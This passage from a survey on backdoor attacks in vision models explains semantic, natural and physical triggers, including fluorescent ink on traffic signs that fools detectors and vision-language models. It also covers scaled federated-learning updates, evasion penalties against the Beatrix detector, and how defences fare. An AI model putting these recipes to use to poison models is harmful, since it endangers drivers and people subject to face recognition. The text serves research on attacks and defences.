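In the Input-Aware attack, the property that triggered images share is harder to isolate, because the cross-trigger case teaches the network to ignore a pattern on the wrong image. In every triggered image, the pattern matches the image according to the generator's rule. No single patch can reproduce that match, but the network has to compute it somewhere between the input and the output, where a defender with access to the network can look for it.

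### Looking for the trace in the network's features

Ma and colleagues built such a defence, Beatrix. Earlier defences of this type mostly compare the average features of clean and triggered images, and under sample-specific attacks these averages lie close together. Beatrix also checks which features occur together. Suppose a layer has $n$ channels, each measuring one kind of feature at $m$ positions, and let $v_{ik}$ be the value of channel $i$ at position $k$. The Gram matrix records how strongly each pair of channels is active in the same places:

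$$G_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} v_{ik}\, v_{jk}$$

Beatrix computes further versions from higher powers of the features, which give more weight to strong activations. For each class, the defender calculates the median of every entry over about 30 clean images and the typical deviation from that median. Beatrix then adds up how far a new image's entries lie outside the normal range for the class the network assigned to it, and flags the image if the total is too high. The defender does not need to know what the trigger looks like or whether it works on other images.

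The table gives F1 scores for detecting individual triggered images. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 100% is perfect. SentiNet is one of the heatmap defences, and SCAn checks whether a class's features form two bell-shaped groups.

| Defence | Fixed triggers, CIFAR-10 | Input-Aware, CIFAR-10 | ISSBA, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 91.7% | 28.3% | 24.6% |
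| SentiNet | 93.5% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 93.5% | 33.0% | 58.0% |
| Beatrix | 97.2% | 97.2% | 98.7% |

The three older defences fail in the way the attackers intended, while Beatrix does as well against changing triggers as against fixed ones. It also identified target classes reliably. Ma and colleagues trained 43 GTSRB networks with the Input-Aware attack, one for each possible target. *Neural Cleanse* flagged 86 classes, of which only eight were real targets. Beatrix's reported rates imply that it found 41 of the 43 targets and raised six false alarms. It could find the target with eight clean images per class. It did somewhat worse against WaNet, catching 89.9% of warped images at a false alarm rate of 5%.

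Attackers who control training can also try to remove the trigger's trace from the classifier's features. Zhong, Qian and Zhang (2022), in *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack*, use a network to choose fewer than 1% of each image's pixels and change them by a single level. They also train the classifier so that the features of triggered images mix with those of clean ones.

Ma and colleagues tested this kind of evasion against their own defence. They added a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for any difference between the Gram matrices of triggered images and those of clean images from the target class. On CIFAR-10, the results were:

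| Penalty $\lambda$ | Benign accuracy | Attack success rate | Triggered images caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 92.7% | 98.1% | 87.2% |
| 0.5 | 89.8% | 94.6% | 51.7% |
| 1 | 69.5% | 85.1% | 14.0% |

Ma and colleagues stress the last row, where the attacker escapes detection only by ruining the classifier. The middle row is more worrying for a defender because Beatrix misses nearly half of the triggered images, while benign accuracy is only about four points lower than in the ordinary Input-Aware attack. The same penalty helped the attacker much less on GTSRB, where Beatrix still caught 93.6% and benign accuracy fell from 99.2% to 93.8%.

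## Semantic triggers made of natural features

A semantic trigger is a meaningful feature of the scene, such as the colour of a car. Photographs with that feature already exist, so the attacker may not have to edit any image at test time. With a sample-specific trigger, the attacker has to compute a new pattern for every image that should activate the backdoor.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, define the difference with two sets. Let $X$ be the images a classifier receives in ordinary use, and $X^*$ the images that activate the backdoor. Then

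$$X^* \cap X = \varnothing \;\;\text{for a patch,} \qquad\text{and}\qquad X^* \subset X \;\;\text{for a semantic trigger.}$$

Every image in the second kind of $X^*$ has two competing labels, the true one and the attacker's. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conclude that $X^*$ must be a small part of $X$, because otherwise the classifier cannot be accurate on both tasks.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an attacker who wants self-driving cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. With a backdoor, every car that runs the model misreads the billboards as they are, so the attacker doesn't have to alter hundreds of them. The attacker can also control when the backdoor fires by choosing a feature that only they can supply, such as an unusual hat.

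### Green cars, racing stripes and a striped wall

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues tested the idea in federated learning, where many participants train copies of a shared model on their own data and a server averages the changes. The server never sees the data. If $G$ is the shared model, $L_i$ the copy that participant $i$ sends back, $n$ the number of participants and $\eta$ a step size, the next shared model is

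$$G + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i (L_i - G)$$

with the sum over the participants selected in that round. The experiment used CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, ten of them selected per round, and $\eta = 1$, so each change counted for only a hundredth. The attacker, who controlled one participant, trained a backdoored model $B$ and submitted $G + 100(B-G)$. Averaging cancels the factor of 100, and the shared model becomes roughly $B$, because the honest changes nearly cancel out once training is almost finished.

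One backdoor made a model label car images with a particular feature as birds. CIFAR-10 already contained 30 images of green cars, 21 of cars with racing stripes and 12 of cars in front of a vertically striped wall. For each feature, the attacker trained on all but three of the images that had it.

After the attacker took part in a single round, the shared model labelled almost 100% of the test images with the feature as birds, and its accuracy on the main task did not fall. The backdoor faded as honest participants continued to train. An attacker who poisoned the data but did not scale up the resulting model update failed to plant the backdoor in one round.

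The success rate was measured on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of only three images, the ones left out of training, so it does not show how the model would treat green cars in general.

The striped wall worked better as a trigger than the green paint. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues suggest that honest participants' updates overwrite the green-car backdoor sooner because green cars are closer to those participants' data. The researchers had made the attack easier by giving the attacker every image with the feature. They report that the attack still succeeds when honest participants have similar images, but that the backdoor disappears faster.

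### Two ordinary features together

A single natural feature may be too common to make a good trigger. *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features* (Lin, Xu et al., 2020) describes an attack that requires two features to appear together. In the paper's example, a face recogniser identifies person A and person B correctly, but outputs "person C" when A and B are in the same picture.

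The attacker controls training and uses a program called a mixer to combine two images. For CIFAR-10, it joins half of one image to half of another. For faces, it cuts out one face and pastes it beside the other. Training uses three kinds of image:

1. Ordinary images with their true labels.
2. Mixtures of two images from the same class, with that class as the label.
3. Mixtures of an image of A and an image of B, with the target class as the label.

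The second group has the same purpose as WaNet's noise mode. Every mixture has a seam where the two images meet, and without this group, the seam alone would predict the target. Lin and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10 with an attack meant to make the network classify a mixture of an aeroplane and a car as "bird". Without the second group, the attack succeeded 98.4% of the time, but the scanner ABS recovered a straight line that worked as a trigger on every image tested. With the second group, the attack's success rate fell to 80.8%, and ABS's best pattern worked on 22% of images, compared with 24% for a clean network.

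| Task | Accuracy of clean model | Benign accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.7% | 82.4% | 80.8% |
| Traffic signs | 94.5% | 94.0% | 85.6% |
| Faces of 1,283 people | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.3% |

The face attack needed only 467 poisoned images, or 0.08% of the training data. It also worked 81.7% of the time when A and B appeared in the background of a third person's picture.

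These success rates come from images made with the mixer, such as half an aeroplane joined to half a car, which don't occur in ordinary photographs. Two smaller tests come closer to real use. Lin and colleagues combined faces by hand in Photoshop, and the attack worked on eight of nine pictures of A and B alone and on seven of nine that included a third person. They also trained object detectors, which find and label every object in a picture, to report a traffic light when a person holds an umbrella overhead. The training and test images were unedited photographs from COCO, a large public collection. The detector scored 0.769 out of 1 for finding the false traffic lights, and it also reported them in a few photographs that the researchers took themselves.

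### Smiles, flowers and sunglasses

Suitable photographs are often scarce, but software can produce more. *FaceHack* (Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos, 2020) used FaceApp, a phone app, to make faces look younger or older, or to add make-up or a smile. In one scenario, an attacker applies the filter to a profile picture on a dating site, and the site's face recogniser mistakes the attacker for a chosen person. These triggers spread across the whole face and differ between people, so they do not fit the assumption that a trigger is a small, fixed pattern.

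In the second scenario, the attacker needs no software at test time. They smile or raise their eyebrows at an automated border gate, and the gate identifies them as someone else. Sarkar and colleagues point out that border staff can ask a traveller to take off glasses but can't ask them to remove a facial expression. To plant the backdoor, the attacker trains the recogniser on correctly labelled expressionless faces and on faces that show the chosen expression and are labelled as the target person.

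VSSC, from 2023, extends editing to ordinary objects. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific and Compatible Triggers*, wanted an object large enough to survive distortion but so fitting that a viewer would not question it. (This is a different team from those behind *Neural Cleanse*, FTrojan and ISBAD.) The attacker only poisons data, in an automated process:

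1. Give the language model GPT-4 the names of the classes and a list of criteria, and ask for suitable objects.
2. Use a diffusion model, which generates and edits pictures from text, to insert each candidate into some sample images.
3. Run a captioning model on the results, and keep the object that it recognises most often.
4. Insert that object into the images to poison, and label them as the target class.
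5. If the captioning model cannot find both the object and the original subject in an image, change the editing settings and try again.

For photographs of dogs, one trigger object is a red flower. The editor adapts the flower's shape, size and position to each picture, so the trigger is sample-specific even though it is always a red flower. Wang and colleagues report that the trigger withstands distortions better than most of the digital triggers they compared it with.

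If only the poisoned images have been edited by the diffusion model, the network could learn traces of the editing instead of the flower, much as it could learn the seam in Lin and colleagues' mixtures. The equivalent of their same-class mixtures would be to edit some clean images in another way and keep their labels. Testing the network on a photograph of a real flower would also show which it had learned, because the photograph has not been edited. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) applies this kind of editing in federated learning, using a model that makes people appear to wear black sunglasses while preserving their identity, pose and background.

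### Attributes with correct labels

All these attackers change labels, but they do not have to. Abbasi and colleagues classify the type of trigger and the labelling strategy as separate choices, so an attacker can combine a natural attribute with clean-label poisoning. For example, to make sunglasses a trigger for person C, the attacker would supply many genuine, correctly labelled photographs of C in sunglasses. Someone checking the data would see nothing odd except how often C wears sunglasses.

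As with clean-label patches and waves, the network can classify the images without using the trigger, here by recognising C's face. Sunglasses may help the attacker a little by covering the eyes. But the network also learns from photographs of other people in sunglasses, labelled with their own names, that sunglasses do not indicate C. An attacker who can only add images of C cannot remove those counterexamples, so a rare accessory should work better than a common one.

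### Triggers already present in public datasets

In *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) looked for objects already in image datasets that could serve as triggers without editing or new photography. They mainly wanted to spare researchers the work of photographing real trigger objects, which can take months. For example, a photograph of a table with a pencil on it can be turned into a poisoned image, with the pencil as the trigger, by relabeling it "chair".

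One method treats a dataset as a network of objects. Objects that appear in the same photographs are linked, and the more photographs they share, the stronger the link. A good trigger appears often and alongside many other objects, so the method ranks objects using centrality measures, which score how well connected each one is. It then selects classes that share photographs with the trigger but seldom with one another. If guitars and motorcycles often appeared together, for example, the model could mistake that combination for the trigger.

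Wenger and colleagues searched Open Images, which has 1.7 million photographs with an average of 9.8 labelled objects each, and ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs. ImageNet labels only one object per photograph, so they used a recognition model to label the others. A hand check of 20 images found that the model had added 14 incorrect labels and missed 16 objects.

An object qualified as a trigger only if it could poison at least five classes, each with at least 200 clean photographs and 50 that included the object. Across the different centrality measures, about 25 objects in ImageNet and nine in Open Images qualified. The Open Images triggers are wheels, tyres, chairs, glasses, sunglasses, jeans, dresses, suits and houseplants. In ImageNet, a doormat can poison the classes for several dog breeds, and a chain-link fence can poison those for tigers, cougars and baseball players.

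The next table gives average results for the three most central triggers in each dataset, in models with ten classes and a poisoning rate of about 20%.

| Training data | Open Images, benign accuracy | Open Images, attack success | ImageNet, benign accuracy | ImageNet, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 79% | 0% | 81% | 0% |
| Classes that may share photographs | 58% | 63% | 59% | 71% |
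| Classes that seldom share photographs | 72% | 68% | 70% | 58% |

Natural triggers work, but much less well than artificial ones, even with a fifth of the training data poisoned. A patch on CIFAR-10 reaches 100% attack success with only 0.3% of the data poisoned. Wenger and colleagues call the loss of benign accuracy small, but at 7 and 11 percentage points it is large enough for a customer to notice. They attribute part of the gap to uneven data, since an earlier hand-made collection of household objects with a bright sticker gave 89% benign accuracy and 84% attack success. Jeans vary in colour, cut and angle, while the sticker always looks much the same.

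### Planted triggers and accidental correlations

Classifiers also learn misleading cues from unpoisoned data. If most training photographs of one bird species show it over water, the model may treat water as evidence for that species and mislabel other birds photographed over water. The water then acts like a semantic trigger that nobody planted.

With dirty-label poisoning, a planted trigger differs from an accidental clue in the training data. A green car labelled "bird" has the wrong label, while the photographs of birds over water are all labelled correctly. The comparison that Seddik and Seddik propose works well in this case, because a defender who removes the mislabelled images and retrains should find that a planted trigger stops working while an accidental clue still works.

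Clean-label attribute poisoning removes this difference. Every photograph of person C in sunglasses is genuine and correctly labeled, so careless collection could have produced the same dataset and the same trained model. One could then distinguish an attack from an accident only by knowing who chose the photographs and why.

A feature's strength is a less reliable guide to whether an attacker planted it. An attacker wants the trigger to override everything else in the picture, whereas water would usually be one clue among several. But some accidental features, like the tennis ball that Khaddaj and colleagues added to photographs, can also override the rest.

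Natural features that act as triggers are common. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for natural equivalents of 20 kinds of planted backdoor in 56 ordinary models downloaded from the internet. They found 315, covering most of the 20 kinds. They consider these as dangerous as planted backdoors because an attacker can exploit either.

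### When innocent images activate the backdoor

Unlike a BadNets square, a natural trigger such as jeans can appear in a photograph by accident. An innocent photograph containing the trigger is no different from the attacker's, so the attack success rate is also the false activation rate among innocent images with that feature. In one Open Images model, jeans worked as a trigger 75% of the time, so about three quarters of similar photographs with jeans would get the wrong label, whether or not an attacker supplied them.

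How often ordinary images activate the backdoor by accident depends on how common the feature is. If a share $q$ of ordinary images contains it, and the backdoor works on a share $s$ of those, then $N$ ordinary images activate the backdoor about $Nqs$ times. Green cars make up about 0.05% of CIFAR-10. Even with $s = 1$, a test on 10,000 images would produce only about five false activations, which are easy to miss among the 500 errors of a model with 95% accuracy. A feature in 5% of images would produce 500 false activations and double the number of errors.

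A rare feature can still reveal the backdoor over time. A service that classifies a million such images would label about 500 green cars as birds. Anyone who looked through the complaints would see that all the mistakes involved green cars.

Rarity also makes the backdoor harder to plant, because the attacker has fewer photographs to train the model on. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues had as few as nine. They compensated by filling 20 places in every training batch of 64 with these images, which an attacker who controls only the training data cannot do. A common feature gives the attacker more photographs, but the clean data then contain more correctly labelled counterexamples, and more ordinary images activate the backdoor by accident. Wenger and colleagues required at least 50 photographs per class, which favours common objects such as chairs and jeans. They excluded human features, such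 as eyes and hands, because these would activate the backdoor by accident too often, but they acknowledge that which triggers are usable depends on the situation.

A smile is an especially poor trigger by this standard. In the border-gate scenario, the recogniser learns to identify anyone with the chosen expression as the target person, so it would give the first few travellers who smiled the same wrong name.

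Composite triggers can reduce false activation. If two independent features each appear in 1% of images, both appear in only 0.01%. But real objects often appear together. The combinations Lin and colleagues chose for COCO, such as a cake with a knife or a person walking a dog, appeared on average in about 0.7% of the training photographs, more than ten times the share of green cars in CIFAR-10.

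The usual measurements can hide this problem. Wenger and colleagues used only photographs without the trigger as clean images, so their benign accuracy does not cover people who happen to wear jeans. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023), which reuses the striped-wall trigger, removes other images with that background from both the honest participants' data and the test set. This makes the trigger unique in the experiment, but an attacker could not make it unique in the real world.

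### Detectors and ordinary objects

Wenger and colleagues ran five defences on models with natural triggers. Their table gives the share of models in which *Neural Cleanse* flagged the target class, and the share of poisoned images that each of the other four defences caught. It does not include false alarms.

| Defence | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Neural Cleanse* | An unusually small pattern that leads to one class | 16% |
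| Activation clustering | Two groups of internal activations within a class | 9.7% |
| Spectral signatures | Training images with unusual features | 65.0% |
| STRIP | Predictions that stay the same under overlays | 4.0% |
| SentiNet | A region that dominates the heatmap | 56.9% |

Spectral signatures caught the most poisoned images, but removing the flagged images and retraining lowered the attack's success by only 4% on average. With a fifth of the training data poisoned, the poisoned images the method missed made up about 7% of the original set, which is more than enough to implant a backdoor.

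SentiNet's result is more promising because a doormat or a fence, like a patch, is a separate object that a heatmap can highlight. The missing false alarm rate matters more here than for patches, because doormats are normal in photographs and a defender cannot tell by looking whether one is a trigger. Heatmaps should help less against a smile or a car's colour, which are part of the object the model is supposed to recognise.

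*Neural Cleanse* also failed to detect composite triggers. It gave the backdoored CIFAR-10 network an anomaly score of 1.26, compared with 1.37 for the clean network. On traffic signs, the backdoored network scored 1.60 and the clean one 1.57. All four scores are below the detection threshold of 2. On the face recogniser, the search had not finished after four days. Lin and colleagues explain that clean networks have natural triggers too. For example, pasting antlers onto almost any picture can make a classifier label it "deer". A composite trigger also consists of ordinary features, so the pattern that the search recovers is about as large as in a clean network.

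Lin and colleagues propose a defence designed for composites. The defender mixes many pairs of images and records the network's predictions. If mixtures that contain an aeroplane and mixtures that contain a car are both classified as "bird" unusually often, the network probably has a backdoor. The defence identified every backdoored CIFAR-10 network they tried, but only when the defender combined images in the same way as the attacker. It also covers only pairs of classes, and it was too slow to complete on the face recogniser.

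Beatrix can be used without knowing how the attacker mixed the images. When Ma and colleagues tested it on the aeroplane-and-car backdoor, it flagged only the "bird" class. The triggered images were again two halves joined by the mixer, and they probably look less natural to the network than a single photograph of a car beside an aeroplane.

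## Physical triggers seen through a camera

A physical trigger is something that an attacker places in the scene, or projects onto it, before the camera takes the picture. A digital trigger requires the attacker to alter the image file before it reaches the classifier. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020) calls this a strong assumption that limits such attacks in practice. An attacker who wears a particular scarf as a trigger doesn't need access to the file, but can't set its pixels directly.

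Write $s$ for a scene, $s+o$ for the same scene with the trigger object $o$ in it, and $C_v$ for a camera working under conditions $v$. The attacker then needs

$$f\big(C_v(s+o)\big) = t$$

for all the conditions that are likely to occur. Distance changes the trigger's size in pixels, and the viewing angle changes its outline. Light changes its colours, movement blurs it, and hair or a passing car can hide part of it.

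Faint digital triggers are hard to reproduce physically. FTrojan's waves change colour values by less than 2 levels out of 255, and ordinary differences in lighting or printing ink easily exceed that. Each square of a checkerboard trigger must fill one pixel, but on a real road sign its size in pixels would depend on the camera's distance. The attacker computes a sample-specific trigger from the input image, which does not exist until the camera takes it. WaNet's warp did survive a phone camera, but only because the attacker had warped the image files before showing them on a screen. *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a physical trigger should be plainly visible, although the same group had earlier designed the nearly invisible LFBA and LADDER triggers.

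### Glasses on real faces

The physical test in BadNets used a single photograph of a stop sign with a Post-it note. In the same year, Chen and colleagues took 50 photographs of people wearing glasses.

They first tested digital glasses on the same 1,283-person network as in their blending experiments. They pasted pictures of black-framed glasses or purple sunglasses onto other people's faces and labelled the results as the target person. With medium-sized glasses, 57 poisoned images gave a success rate of about 90%, and different glasses never activated the backdoor.

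The attacker can also hide the glasses in the training data by blending them in at a ratio of 0.2, then use them at full strength in the attack. With 57 poisoned images, attacks using the purple sunglasses still succeeded more than 90% of the time, but attacks using large black-framed glasses succeeded only 7.25% of the time. The black frames needed about ten times as many poisoned images to match the sunglasses. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face.

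For the physical test, the researchers photographed five friends from five angles each, wearing real black sunglasses and real red-framed reading glasses. They found that the blended attack needed real photographs in the training data as well as edited ones. For each test, they therefore poisoned the data with 20 photographs of four people and up to 180 edited images, then tested the network on the fifth person's five photographs.

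The sunglasses reached 100% success for two of the five people with 40 poisoned images, half of them real photographs. For the other three, success stayed below 100% even with 200. The reading glasses were less reliable, although they reached at least 20% for everyone with 80 poisoned images. With five test photographs, 20% means one worked. Chen and colleagues consider even this a serious threat, since an attacker may need only one angle that works. Some photographs worked even though they showed little more than the side of the glasses.

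These numbers are too small to rank people or networks. With the reading glasses, 20 poisoned images gave one person 100% success on VGG-Face, but 200 were not enough for the same person on the first network. The network could also have learned something about the camera or the room, because all the real photographs in the training set had the target's label, while the clean images were video frames from YouTube. Photographs of the same friends without glasses would have been a useful control, but all 50 photographs show one of the two trigger pairs. The gap between the sunglasses and the reading glasses still suggests that the glasses themselves mattered.

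### Seven objects and ten volunteers

Wenger and colleagues ran a much larger study of everyday objects as triggers. They photographed ten volunteers with a phone, indoors and outdoors, and collected 535 clean images and 2,670 with a trigger. The seven triggers were dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. The attacker could only add mislabelled photographs to the training data. The victim took a network already trained on other faces and retrained its last layers.

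The table shows success rates when a quarter of the training images were poisoned, averaged over runs with each volunteer as the target. The last column gives the lowest benign accuracy among the three networks. Networks without a backdoor scored 99% to 100%.

| Trigger | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet | Lowest benign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% | 98% | 96% | 90% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 94% | 99% |
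| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| White tape | 98% | 95% | 81% | 94% |
| Bandana | 98% | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| Earrings | 69% | 58% | 85% | 63% |

Six of the seven objects worked well on nearly every network. Wenger and colleagues call the effect on clean images negligible. This is true of VGG16 for these six triggers, but the dots and tattoos lowered ResNet50's accuracy on clean images by about nine percentage points. The attack also had a measured success rate of 10% on networks without a backdoor. This suggests that the measure includes photographs of the target person, which these networks label correctly, so the true rates are slightly lower than those in the table.

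The earrings failed even with heavier poisoning. At a 40% poisoning rate, their success rate on VGG16 was 80%, but benign accuracy had dropped to 75%. Wenger and colleagues attribute the failure to position, because face recognisers rely more on features near the centre of the face than at its edges. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, explained their glasses' results by the area covered. The dot stickers support the explanation based on position, as they cover little of the face but work almost perfectly. Hair and a turned head can also hide an earring, which may explain part of the failure.

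At a 25% poisoning rate, the attack added about 143 poisoned photographs to 428 clean ones, of which only about 43 showed the target. Roughly three quarters of the images labeled with the target's name were therefore poisoned, and a person checking that class would notice. The test was also easier than the one with glasses in one respect, because the same ten people appeared in training and testing, so the network had usually seen each test subject wearing the trigger. Chen and colleagues tested the glasses only on people whose faces were new to the network.

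Wenger and colleagues also report that a network trained on digitally pasted objects responded when a person wore the real object. In a small test outside face recognition, a smiley sticker succeeded more than 90% of the time on nine classes of object at a 10% poisoning rate. Four defences failed against the physical triggers: spectral signatures, *Neural Cleanse*, STRIP and activation clustering. Their explanation is that these defences rely on poisoned and clean images producing different behaviour inside the network, and the difference was not clear enough with real objects on real faces.

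### Triggers made of light

An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign cannot choose which cars it affects, and someone has to remove it afterwards. The attacker can instead use light, which can be switched on and off. *LaserGuider* (2024) describes an attack that shines a laser spot on a traffic sign. The attack fails when the spot is too bright or too dim for the network to recognise. The spot can also make the sign look like a different one. In one case, an overexposed blue spot resembled the slanted arrow on a "motor vehicle lane" sign, and the network gave that label instead of the attacker's.

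A visible laser beam can also lead people back to the attacker. *FIGhost* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses fluorescent ink that is transparent in ordinary light and glows red under an ultraviolet lamp. The attacker paints the sign with it in advance and later switches on the lamp from a distance. The attacker also controls training and publishes the backdoored model for others to download.

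The attacked models are two object detectors and two vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about a picture, rather than plain classifiers. The backdoor can make them miss a sign, identify a blank sign as a stop sign, or misidentify one sign as another.

Yuan and colleagues wanted the glowing mark to pass for graffiti. They scored real graffiti on six criteria, including how common it is and how much it obscures the sign, and chose a red heart in the upper half of the sign. The heart must fit on signs of any shape, and the triangle is the tightest case. Suppose a sign is $w$ wide and $h$ high, and the heart fills a square of side $a$ centred a quarter of the way down. The top edge of that square is $h/4 - a/2$ below the triangle's tip, where the triangle is $(h/4-a/2)\,w/h$ wide. Setting this width equal to $a$ gives the largest heart that fits:

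$$a = \frac{hw}{4h+2w}$$

For a sign 60 cm wide and high, the largest heart is 10 cm across.

To prepare the network for changing conditions, they photographed the glowing heart at different distances, lamp strengths and levels of daylight. They used a video-interpolation model, which generates the frames between two given ones, to fill in conditions they had not photographed. They then pasted these hearts into the training images.

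The main test used 104 photographs taken with the camera and a 120-watt lamp both 5 metres from the sign. Success rates ranged from 94.2% to 100% across the four models, three goals and two training datasets. The next table shows how light affected the attack that makes a model mistake one sign for another.

| Conditions | Faster R-CNN (detector) | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 lux | 100% | 100% | 97.1% |
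| 1,000 lux | 100% | 100% | 96.2% |
| 2,000 lux | 92.3% | 95.2% | 91.3% |
| 3,000 lux | 88.5% | 90.4% | 83.7% |
| Sunny weather | 95.2% | 96.2% | 94.2% |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the others. Daylight on a clear day is well over 10,000 lux, so the sunny test should have been the hardest, unless the sign was in deep shade. Success was already falling as the light increased, and the measured levels stop far below ordinary daylight. The ink is therefore a credible trigger at dusk or under heavy cloud, but the evidence for bright days is weak. In rain and fog, success rates were between 87.5% and 93.3%.

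The attack succeeded much less often once the camera was more than 20 metres from the sign. Yuan and colleagues consider this unimportant because a car acts on a sign only when it is close, but at 50 km/h a car covers 20 metres in about a second and a half. The lamp worked equally well at any distance up to 5 metres, then gradually lost its effect, and the attack may fail when the lamp is more than 20 metres away. A 40-watt lamp lowered success to between 84% and 89%, and power above 100 watts brought no further gain. Yuan and colleagues do not report testing the viewing angle, although a sign beside the road looks narrower as a car approaches it.

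### From pasted triggers to photographed ones

Pasting triggers into training images is easy, but a network trained on those images may not respond to the real object. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) reports that attacks trained with a fixed trigger weaken when its position or appearance changes. *BadDet+* (2026), by Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, reports that a 2024 study led by Bao Gia Doan (not the Doan behind LIRA) found the same problem with real triggers on traffic signs. That study and the ones described below test attacks on object detectors, so their results may not carry over to classifiers. A detector can, for example, draw several boxes with different labels around the same object.

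Dunnett and colleagues measured the gap between pasted and physical triggers, using a blue square. They trained detectors on street images with the square pasted onto traffic signs, then tested them on new images with pasted squares and on the Doan team's photographs of signs with real squares on them. The table shows how often the detector missed a triggered sign. The simple attack removes the labels for triggered signs from the training data.

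| Detector | Simple attack, pasted | Simple attack, photographed | BadDet+, pasted | BadDet+, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 59.0% | 14.5% | 93.8% | 59.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.2% | 0.5% | 94.9% | 62.0% |
| DINO | 94.4% | 70.3% | 97.8% | 85.2% |
| YOLOv5 | 65.1% | 35.5% | 93.0% | 65.6% |

BadDet+ does better because the attacker controls training and changes the loss function. Whenever the detector draws a box that closely overlaps a triggered sign, training adds the penalty

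$$-\log\big[1-\sigma(z-\tau)\big]$$

where $z$ is the score of the sign's true class, $\tau$ is a threshold, and $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty is almost zero when $z$ is far below $\tau$ and grows without limit as $z$ rises above it, so the detector learns to suppress the true label. Even so, success was 13 to 34 percentage points lower on photographs than on pasted triggers.

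In attacks that change a sign's label, the penalty also reduced how often Faster R-CNN reported the correct label. With ordinary poisoning, the detector gave the attacker's label to 94.1% of photographed signs, but it also drew a box with the correct label on 99.0% of them. The 94.1% is misleading because a car would have received both labels. With BadDet+, the attacker's label appeared on 89.8% of the signs and the correct one on only 26.8%. The penalty did not help on YOLOv5, where the attack succeeded on 82.1% of photographed signs with ordinary poisoning and 67.7% with BadDet+.

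Varying the trigger's position in training made less difference than changing the loss. When Dunnett and colleagues placed the square at random, the share of photographed signs that BadDet+ hid rose by one to three percentage points on three detectors and fell by eight on DINO. Its success rate at changing labels fell slightly on all four. The comparison favours fixed positions, because the networks trained with them were tested on photographs with the square in the same place as in training. An attacker who cannot control the square's position might accept a loss of a few points.

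Training on photographs of the real trigger appears to close the gap more directly. Morph, the Doan team's method, inserts such photographs into the training images. In tests by Dunnett and colleagues, Morph changed labels more often on photographed signs than on pasted ones with all four detectors, for example 76.7% against 60.0% on FCOS. On photographs, however, it succeeded less often than ordinary poisoning with every detector.

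*DETOUR* varies the view of the trigger as well as its position. Liu and colleagues photographed a mug from many sides and pasted these views into training images at random sizes and places. They trained DETR, a transformer-based detector, and compared the mug with a fixed patch that was always in the top left corner during training. They then moved each trigger, 50 pixels wide, across the 640-pixel-wide test images in steps of 50 pixels.

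| Attacker's goal | Fixed patch, corner | Fixed patch, average position | Mug, corner | Mug, average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel every object | 85.2% | 4.5% | 84.7% | 82.6% |
| Make an object disappear | 96.7% | 16.2% | 97.7% | 90.6% |

The fixed patch hardly worked outside its corner, so a detector does not automatically learn to recognise a trigger wherever it appears. In a separate test of size, a patch that was 50 pixels wide in training succeeded 87% of the time at that width, but less than 10% of the time at 10 pixels, which is how wide it would look from five times as far away.

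These results show that varied training makes the trigger work at new positions and sizes, but not that a real mug would activate the backdoor, because Liu and colleagues pasted the mug into the test images too. A pasted mug keeps the lighting of its original photograph and casts no shadow on the new scene. *Detector Collapse* (2024) did activate its backdoor with a real object, a basketball. Fixed patterns in that study became much less reliable as distance and angle changed, so it used a diffusion model to edit varied basketballs into the training images. It calculated each success rate from 100 video frames.

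Zhao and colleagues do not paste anything into the images. Their trigger is a person under an umbrella, much like one of the composite triggers that Lin and colleagues tested. The umbrella's bounding box must extend past both sides of the person's box, and the top of the person's box must lie between the top and bottom edges of the umbrella's. The attacker finds 1,779 such photographs in COCO, 1.5% of the training set, and changes only their labels, for instance from "person" to "stop sign".

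Zhao and colleagues tested the attack with phone videos. As a person turned through a full circle 5.5 metres from the camera, the detector gave the false label in 99.9% of frames with YOLOv3 and 95.7% with YOLOv8. At distances from 1 to 17 metres, the rates were 98.7% and 99.5% respectively. They attribute these rates to the arrangement of the two objects, which changes less with light and viewpoint than a colour or pattern does. The training data may matter as much, since COCO already shows people under umbrellas in many real conditions. However, this kind of trigger gives the attacker less control over when the backdoor activates. When the umbrella was near the edge of the permitted area, the backdoor sometimes failed to activate, or activated by mistake in up to 11% of the frames that should not have triggered it.

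### Small tests in staged scenes

The number of images in these tests can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The nine umbrella videos contain about 17,100 frames, but at 60 frames a second that is less than five minutes of footage, showing two umbrellas and very few people. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the videos amount to far fewer than 17,100 separate trials.

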